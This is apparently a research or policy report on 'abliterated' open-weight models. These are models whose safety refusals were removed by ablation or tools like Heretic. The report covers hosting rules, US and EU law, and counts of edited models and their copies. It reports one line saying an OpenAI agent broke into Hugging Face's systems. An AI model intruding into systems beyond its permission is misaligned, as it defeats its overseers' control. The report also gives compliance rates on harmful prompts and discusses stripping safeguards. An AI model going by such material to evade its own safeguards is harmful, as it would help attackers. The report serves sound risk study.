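Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that such models are "a natural magnet for the bad guys". He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and offering the result to everyone. He does not call for a complete ban, but suggests that conversations with Hugging Face about what it hosts may be needed.

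Woodward also acknowledges that unrestricted models help security professionals investigate vulnerabilities, according to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article. The same models will also find flaws for attackers, which makes a simple rule difficult.

George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, is more worried about what the models can do. He said at a conference in November that open-weight models are almost as good as the most advanced ones and are available to anyone, "regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He later called abliterated models "certainly problematic".

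CrowdStrike sells protection against attacks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise the threat. But Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 support Kurtz's claims about capability. They also show that Hugging Face would have a limited effect by removing edited models, because a skilled attacker can still edit the original.

Weidmann, Heretic's creator, denies that removing refusals gives a model a harmful purpose. "It turns a model into an answering machine," Weidmann told Stokel-Walker. In an interview with NPR, Weidmann compared AI to a search engine and objected that a few companies decide what is acceptable. Weidmann also argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structures forever".

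Weidmann says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody can easily check this, because people run the models on their own computers. In one case reported by NPR, someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. Such cases show that some people want these models for violence, but not how many.

The argument about power is a good reason to keep open-weight models available, but a weaker reason for Hugging Face to host every edited version, because people can make their own with Heretic. The people who rely on hosted versions include researchers short of time and the less skilled attackers Woodward worries about.

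Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of these models do not outweigh their risks, partly because publishers lose control of the models once they release them.

Arditi would like researchers to look for a way to let people customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions. This may be useful for future models, but it does not help Hugging Face decide what to do about the edited models people have already uploaded.

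### What a researcher can rely on

A researcher can try to keep an edited model on Hugging Face by stating a research purpose, describing the model neutrally or gating access to it, but none of these guarantees that it will stay up.

Hugging Face's security clause has no exception for research. GitHub is clearer, as its rules expressly allow "dual-use content" and security research. Hugging Face says in its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* that it analyses the tensions in each context, so a research purpose could still count in a model's favour.

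How much a researcher's purpose counts probably depends on the edit. A researcher who ablates a general model to study refusal can truthfully say that it was not designed for attacks. That would be harder to say of the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained to be as good as possible at hacking, even though OpenAI made it to estimate a risk. If OpenAI had posted that version on Hugging Face, it might have broken the rules despite OpenAI's good reasons for making it.

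A neutral description seems more useful, since the one removal that Stokel-Walker reports involved a model openly branded for attacks. In its rules on fake media, GitHub says it considers how a project is configured and marketed. Hugging Face has not published a similar test for edited models, but the word "designed" in its rules could support one.

The description also has to be accurate. If a researcher trained a model on exploits and called it a general assistant, users would not know what they were downloading, and Hugging Face would have good reason to distrust the publisher once it found out. A useful model card would name the original model and the study, explain why the weights are public and give the measured refusal rate. It would not advertise the model's ability to write malware.

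The effect of a gate is the least clear. One of the surviving models has a gate, but ungated models advertised for attacks survived too, so the gate may have made no difference. The security clause applies to the content whether or not people have to log in to get it.

| What a researcher might post | How the security clause probably applies |
|---|---|
| A general model without refusals, described neutrally | Allowed, judging by the many that remain |
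| The same model, advertised for attacks | Forbidden, although Hugging Face has left some online |
| A model trained further to be good at hacking | Probably forbidden, even for a risk study |
| A refusal direction or run record | Probably allowed, because neither can write anything by itself |
| Labels, checksums and refusal counts | Allowed |

Researchers in Australia may have an additional duty. A passage in the policy, which appears to apply only to Australian users, tells them to take steps before uploading to minimise the risk that people could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation material or "pro-terror material". An Australian user who posted a model without refusals would find it hard to show that they had minimised the risk of pro-terror material, since the edited models in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied with nearly all of its requests.

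Restricted content is "subject to immediate action", according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, so a researcher may get no warning. Hugging Face can also suspend or close the whole account, which could take the labels and logs offline as well as the model. It is safer to keep the labels and logs on another site, along with a private copy of the weights.

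Hugging Face can also impose a milder sanction by lowering a model's ranking, according to ConductAtlas. This would suit many research models, because readers of a paper can follow a direct link while casual visitors are less likely to come across the model. A researcher who disagrees with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified out-of-court dispute body.

### What NVIDIA's purchase changes

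NVIDIA agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion. The agreement has so far not changed the rules on edited models. The purchase had not closed by 4 December, and NVIDIA still aimed to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, NVIDIA's chief executive promised that Hugging Face would remain open to models "from every model builder" (Huang, 2026). Huang also says that NVIDIA can help improve safety and model evaluation, but does not discuss content rules or edited models. "Every model builder" could include people who edit models, or only the companies that train the originals.

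Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, notes that the US Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give NVIDIA control of a key distribution point for AI. The inquiry concerns competition, but control of distribution also matters for research. If one company owns the main host and tightens its rules, the models used in many published studies could become unavailable at once.

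The purchase would also give NVIDIA a conflict of interest that Hugging Face does not have now. NVIDIA's 2025 Open Model License restricts weakening a model's guardrails, and NVIDIA would own both the model and the site hosting the edited copy. It could remove the copy without sending a notice to anyone else. It could avoid suspicion by publishing its reasons for each removal and treating edited NVIDIA models like other companies' edited models.

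### US federal law

As of September 2026, no US federal policy required developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Removing a model's refusals therefore removes no safeguard that federal law required. The Trump administration had introduced a framework for safety checks before release, but it is voluntary, is aimed at major developers and does not cover open-source models.

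Companies can therefore build a business on edited models. In late August a start-up launched a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, for work such as offensive hacking and security testing. The start-up says the model still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without oversight.

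General criminal law still applies to people who publish models. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers breaking into computers and knowingly sending code to damage them. Another federal law makes it a crime to distribute bomb-making information intending that someone use it in a violent crime, or to give it to a person known to be planning one.

Both laws depend heavily on what the person knew or intended. A researcher who posts a general model for strangers usually neither intends nor knows of any particular crime. Someone who advertises a model for break-ins, or sends it to a person who has described a planned attack, is in a much weaker legal position. Describing a model honestly and neutrally therefore helps a researcher legally as well as under Hugging Face's rules.

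Federal law also leaves Hugging Face fairly free to choose what it hosts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from civil claims over what their users post and over content they remove in good faith. Congress passed it in 1996 with messages and web pages in mind, so a court might have to decide how far it covers a file that can generate new text.

In late April 2026, the counterterrorism centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha demonstrated abliterated models to House lawmakers. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, said it was frightening how readily available such software was on "kind of the black market". NPR's report a month later points out that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets, and mentions no bill.

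That correction matters for anyone drafting a law, because a ban on secret sales would miss the main source of these models. A ban on hosting them would have to define which models it covered. If Congress borrowed the phrase "designed to", courts would have to decide, as Hugging Face does, whether it covers models that merely lack safeguards.

The United States was considering a broader restriction, a ban on open-weight models, in August 2026, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026). The debate came just after GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, had helped contain an OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems, which gave opponents of a ban a good example of defensive use.

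### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies and people who provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Providers must, for example, document the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some of the documentation duties do not apply to models released under a free and open-source licence.

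Someone who edits another company's model can become a provider too. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission said this happens if the edit significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a practical test, it suggested treating the person as a provider if the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or certain other media. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, which brings further duties to assess and reduce it. An editor who can't find or estimate the number of operations used to train the original model uses a third of the relevant threshold instead.

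| Original model | Computing at which an editor becomes a provider |
|---|---|
| Training computing known | One third of that amount |
| Training computing unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²² operations |
| Training computing unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |

A cheap edit comes nowhere near these figures. Young's slower searches took a median of 81 minutes on one graphics processor. Suppose the processor performed 10¹⁵ operations a second for the whole time. The search would have used

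81 × 60 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations,

which is nearly 7,000 times below the lowest threshold in the table. The same processor would have to run for more than a year to reach it.

Further training takes more computing but usually stays below the threshold as well. At $2 an hour, $200 would rent such a processor for 100 hours, enough for 3.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a ninetieth of the threshold. A million dollars, the budget OpenAI imagined for its attacker, would buy about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which could exceed a third of the computing used for some smaller models.

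A measure based on computing suits edits that add new abilities, because these generally need a lot of training. It works poorly for safety removal, which can change within minutes whether a model will help with an attack. The Commission calls its one-third test indicative, so it could argue that an edit had significantly changed the systemic risk of a powerful model despite using little computing. The guidelines also do not bind courts. For an ordinary edit of a mid-sized model, however, a researcher can reasonably conclude that the provider duties do not apply.

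If someone did cross the threshold, their duties as a provider would cover only the change, not the original training. For a model with systemic risk, those duties would include reducing that risk, which would be very hard to reconcile with publishing a version whose safeguards no longer work.

The Act also excludes models that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research. A model kept on a university server fits this description well, but a public download fits less well because anyone can use it for any purpose. Limiting downloads to named research teams through manual approval would make the exclusion easier to claim, although an edit far below the threshold is unlikely to need it.

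## Copies of edited models: whether withholding changes what is available

A researcher who complies with the law and the host's rules may still worry that publishing an edited model will help someone misuse it. A common answer is that similar models are already public, so one more makes little difference. Young relied partly on this argument, and the 2024 team made a similar one about its method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "marginal risk" to mean the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose.

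The argument that withholding an edited model makes little difference depends on a prediction that anyone who wanted the model would find another that served them about as well. Researchers can check whether other models are available by counting those already public, but they have to compare the models to learn whether another would serve about as well. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations of open-weight models don't make such comparisons systematically.

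### How 10a Labs counted edited models

The security company 10a Labs published the most detailed count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. It covers models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched the site with 55 keywords, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything from 15 prolific publishers. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the resulting 17,727 candidates based on their descriptions and other details.

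GPT-5 filtered out about 30% as irrelevant. The remaining 12,360 included 3,471 originals, meaning models whose publishers had deliberately removed the safeguards by ablation, further training or a related method. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of such models. The rest were 547 merges, which blend several models into one, and 178 datasets.

A compressed copy stores each parameter in fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes instead of 54, which fits in the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Dividing the copies by the originals gives the study's main figure:

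8,164 ÷ 3,471 ≈ 2.4 copies per original.

The average hides a large difference between publishers. Other people made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals from huihui-ai, whose models Fafuła used, or roughly nine copies each. For everyone else the average is

(8,164 − 1,800) ÷ (3,471 − 192) ≈ 1.9.

10a Labs also found that Heretic increased production. Publishers uploaded about 89 originals a month before its release in November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

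These figures count download pages, so one model in three compressed formats can count as three copies. Nobody checked GPT-5's sorting by hand, and 10a Labs did not measure how often it was wrong.

### The applications and the 25% judged malicious

10a Labs then searched GitHub for software that uses these models. It started with 44,705 candidates and kept 1,643 applications that integrate an edited model, use one by default or recommend one. General chatbots made up 37% of them, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs each made up 16%.

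The company classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, generating malware or producing content "that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". It had no category for harmless applications and classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because people could use them for either legitimate or harmful purposes.

An AI classifier made these judgements in a single pass, again without a human check. If it caught every malicious application but also mislabelled one in ten of the others as malicious, about 137 of the 411 would be mistakes and the true share would be 17%.

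The last part of the definition is also broad enough to include erotic role-play, which many people would not call malicious. Security tools are hard to judge from their descriptions, because a program for testing a company's own defences can look much like one for attacking someone else's.

The 25% is a share of applications, not users. All 1,643 applications together had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), an average of seven each. Most of them probably have few users, though a criminal needs only one working copy.

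### A smaller share in an earlier study

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of cybercrime, found a much lower share of malicious applications. It identified 229 applications on GitHub that used models without safeguards. Two security professionals reviewed the candidates over seven days and classed 14 applications, or 6%, as malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, and the reviewers considered most of the others benign.

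Some of the difference may be real, because 10a Labs collected its data later, when people were creating more of these applications. But the two teams also used different definitions and judges, so nobody can tell from the two percentages whether malicious use has become more common.

Lin and colleagues found further evidence of misuse in 52 web services running on such models, 43 of which offered sexual role-play or storytelling, help with hacking, or malicious code. They also found 32 listings on three underground forums. Some advertised finished services, and in others experienced users explained how to build a private substitute from free models.

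### Why copies outlast an original

The people who remove safeguards and the people who repackage the results are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 publishers of original edited models and at least 1,011 repackagers, and only 24% of the first group also repackaged models. If a researcher deletes an edited model, or Hugging Face removes it, the copies stay online under accounts the researcher does not control.

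Repackaging is partly automated. The largest repackager, an account called mradermacher, had published 2,905 compressed copies and takes public requests. Posting only the full-size weights therefore may not stop people with ordinary computers from running the model.

Copies also spread to other sites. Lin and colleagues looked for the models in their study on five other hosting platforms and found 33% of them on at least one, mostly on the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope. People can also get copies through Ollama, a program with its own model library that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Hugging Face cannot remove copies from any of these places or from people's own computers.

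A host could search for identical files by their checksums, but this would miss compressed copies because compression changes the checksum. Compression also does not restore the refusals that editing removed. When Lin and colleagues tested a sample of models with harmful requests, the compressed models complied with 68% and the models they came from with 72%.

Removing an original can therefore hinder research more than it hinders misuse. A compressed copy will still answer harmful requests, but it is not the model the paper measured, and compression seems to have distorted the results of Fafuła's pilot.

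10a Labs gives the example of Triangle104, a Hugging Face account with 936 compressed copies. The account disappeared after the company had collected its data. The company says the models still exist as further copies, but does not say how many it found. It is also unclear whether Hugging Face or the owner removed the account.

Three accounts, including Triangle104 and mradermacher, made 52% of the compressed copies. Hugging Face could therefore reduce availability more by acting against a few such accounts than by removing originals one at a time. Others could start making the copies instead, so the effect might not last.

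### Why the totals differ

Several other totals count different things. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "roleplay". NPR gave its figures for abliterated models alongside research by NCITE, a counterterrorism centre in Nebraska.

| Source | Period | What the total includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Originals altered by any method, without copies | 3,471 |
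| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Lin and colleagues | Up to July 2025 | All models without safeguards, including copies and models that never had any | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Up to September 2025 | Text models found by keyword, including copies | 8,608 |
| NPR | 2024 | Models listed as abliterated | About 600 |
| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |

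Lin and colleagues have the largest total partly because they counted models that nobody had edited. The model on their list with the most downloads, almost 20 million, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model that Mistral released without safeguards. They attributed only 548 of the 11,598 models to abliteration, and put compressed copies in a separate category.

NPR's figure of over 6,000 almost certainly includes copies. 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals of every kind by early March, and at 338 a month, publishers would have added about 1,000 more by the end of May. The tenfold growth NPR reports is therefore in listings. The number of separately edited models has also risen quickly, but NPR's two figures don't measure that increase.

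A researcher cannot learn from these totals whether an edited version of a particular model exists. Sokhansanj counted 4,386 altered models based on Llama, but they span many Llama versions and sizes. A researcher has to search for edited versions of the exact original model, as Young did.

### One more version of a popular model

The data support the argument best when a model already has many edited versions. Most users go to a few familiar publishers. In Sokhansanj's data, the 20 accounts with the most downloads accounted for 85.8% of the total of 43.1 million. They hosted 4,647 models, with an average of

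43,100,000 × 0.858 ÷ 4,647 ≈ 8,000 downloads each.

The other 1,283 accounts hosted 3,961 models, which averaged about 1,500 downloads each. Hugging Face does not report downloads for about a tenth of the models, so both averages are approximate. A new version from an unfamiliar university account would probably belong to the second group.

The applications are concentrated too, with 30% of those in 10a Labs' study using models from one family, Dolphin. The number of new applications also began to rise quickly in mid-2025, months before Heretic increased the supply of originals. A shortage of edited models does not seem to have held developers back.

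Withholding one more version of a widely edited model therefore probably changes little. The data cannot prove this, because they contain no case in which a researcher withheld a model and someone recorded what the people who wanted it did instead.

### A first version, a better one or an easier format

The first edited version of a model could matter more than later ones, since nobody can download an alternative yet. How long it stays the only one depends on demand. *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article from West Point's counterterrorism centre about Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release. For a popular new model, a researcher who publishes first may make an edited version available less than a week sooner.

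For a neglected model such as OLMo 2, Young's edited versions may remain the only ones for a long time, but the lack of earlier versions suggests that few people wanted one. The most worrying case is a capable model that is hard to edit, because people may want an edited version and be unable to make it themselves. Both cases appear as a model with no edited versions, so counts of edited versions cannot distinguish them.

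Edited models vary in quality, so releasing a better one could also change what is available. Sokhansanj gave 20 of them 50 harmful prompts each. They complied with 80.0% on average, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points, so some still refused many of the prompts. Finding an edited version online therefore does not show that it works as well as the new one.

Tests like Sokhansanj's can show this, and they can be reused. One of the 20 models was an edited version of Mistral-Small-2409. Young knew of a public edited version of that model but did not test one. The two sets of results are not directly comparable because the prompts and judges differed, but Young could have run the same file through the tests in the November study.

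Other people can also use a new model to build others. The most compliant model in Sokhansanj's tests was a merge that included another of the 20 models, and it refused less than that component did. A release that adds little by itself may contribute to something stronger later. Nobody can predict this from the totals, but someone could trace it afterwards if the publisher of the merge listed its components.

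The evidence on easier formats is mixed. In 10a Labs' study, 43% of the applications mentioned Ollama in their instructions, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. The rise in new applications also coincided with improvements to Ollama's library. These findings suggest that convenience matters more to developers than the number of models, although the timing could be a coincidence.

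Sokhansanj's data seem to suggest the opposite. Compressed models made up 47.5% of the listings but only 10.1% of the downloads. The download share is probably too low, because Sokhansanj had to infer compression from incomplete labels. The repackager mradermacher alone accounted for 21.5% of all downloads. Hugging Face's figures also don't include downloads through Ollama's own library.

A researcher who publishes a model in a convenient format may therefore increase its use, at least among people building applications. Someone else would probably soon repackage a popular model anyway, but might not repackage an obscure one.

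### When every author makes the same argument

The main objection to justifying a release by what is already available is that each release gives the next author another one to cite. Young gated the edited OLMo 2 models because no others seemed to exist. The next researcher to edit OLMo 2 will find Young's models and could cite them as a reason to publish without a gate.

According to 10a Labs, 61% of the people who published originals, about 644 people, had published only one. Each of them could truthfully have said that one more model would make no difference, but together their models make up nearly a fifth of the 3,471 originals. If all of them had held back, more than four-fifths of the originals would still have been published.

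The problem is worse when each model is slightly better than the last. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares this to a frog in slowly heating water. For example, suppose the best public version of a model refuses 20% of harmful requests, and researchers consider a new version acceptable if it refuses at most 3 points less than the best one available. After five such releases, the best version refuses only

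20 − 5 × 3 = 5%.

Every author followed the rule, but it would not have allowed any of them to publish the fifth model at the start. The report proposes deciding first how much risk is tolerable and measuring each release against that fixed limit. Wallace and colleagues judged that OpenAI's gpt-oss added little risk, but they similarly warned that developers should also consider absolute risk, because a series of open-weight releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release added much.

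A fixed limit for edited models would be hard to set because it would have to cover what a model can do as well as how often it refuses. A weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one that sometimes refuses. But even a rough limit, such as extra review for any edited model above a certain score on a hacking test, would stop authors from using each other's releases as the baseline.

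### Whether existing models are good enough for defenders

Authors can reply that their releases also help people who build defences, because teams can compare results more easily if they test on the same edited models.

The argument that defenders need the new model is in tension with the argument that withholding it would not hinder misuse because similar models are already public. If the public models are close enough for misuse, defenders could presumably use them too. An author who makes both arguments has to explain why existing models are an adequate substitute for one group and not the other.

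Someone looking for harmful answers only needs a model that gives them, however it was made, whereas a defender needs to know the editing method, the exact model that was edited and the measured refusal rate, and needs the file to stay the same. Of the originals that 10a Labs found, 21% had no information about the method. For another 17%, the publisher said only that it was some form of abliteration.

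A well-documented academic model can therefore help defenders more than misusers, even when many similar models are public. This favours releasing fewer models with better documentation. It gives little support to releasing a model much more compliant or capable than the alternatives, because misusers would benefit too.

Giving the files only to approved teams would slow defenders down. Whether that delay is justified depends on how much a public release would add to misuse, which nobody has yet measured for any academic model.

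### Measuring the effect of one release

Download counts are the easiest evidence to collect. Hugging Face reports them for each model page, but they do not measure how many people have the model. Someone who runs a model on a new rented computer every day may download it every day, and someone who copies it from a friend is not counted. A high count could also come from people working on defences.

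A researcher could test whether releasing edited models raises total downloads or only shifts them from one version to another. Starting with edited versions of 20 models, all already considered acceptable to publish, the researcher could release ten, chosen at random, and hold the rest back for three months. If total downloads of edited versions rose by about the same amount for both groups of original models, the new releases would mostly have drawn downloads from existing versions. With 20 models, the test could detect only a large effect, but the delay would have few drawbacks.

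To see how far a model had spread, the researcher could search Hugging Face, Ollama and GitHub for its name some months later, count the derivatives and compare the total with the average of 2.4 copies. 10a Labs traced 73 repackaged versions of an edited Mistral model that the company Venice.ai had commissioned. Searching by name misses copies whose publishers renamed the model and did not credit the source.

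Another approach is to look at which models people run. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running Ollama. Most ran the same handful of models in identical formats. A similar scan could look for a particular academic model, but it would miss computers that are not exposed to the internet, which probably include those of careful criminals.

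Misuse traced to a specific release would be the most direct evidence, but it is the hardest to get. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, involving at least 11 tools. To trace a case to one release, investigators would need to recover the model file or find where the suspect had named it. They would then have to judge whether the suspect could have done the same with another model.

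Forums may give earlier signs. The listings that Lin and colleagues found referred to 61 models, so a researcher could watch for mentions of a new release and note why people recommend it. If users say they switched because the older versions refused too much, that is evidence against the claim that existing models were just as good. A lack of such comments would be weaker evidence for the claim, because most discussions are private.

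Before publishing, a researcher can compare the new model with the best edited version already public. Refusal rates alone would not show which model gives more useful help, so specialists could grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This would show whether the public model is a substitute for the new one, though not how many people would use the new one.
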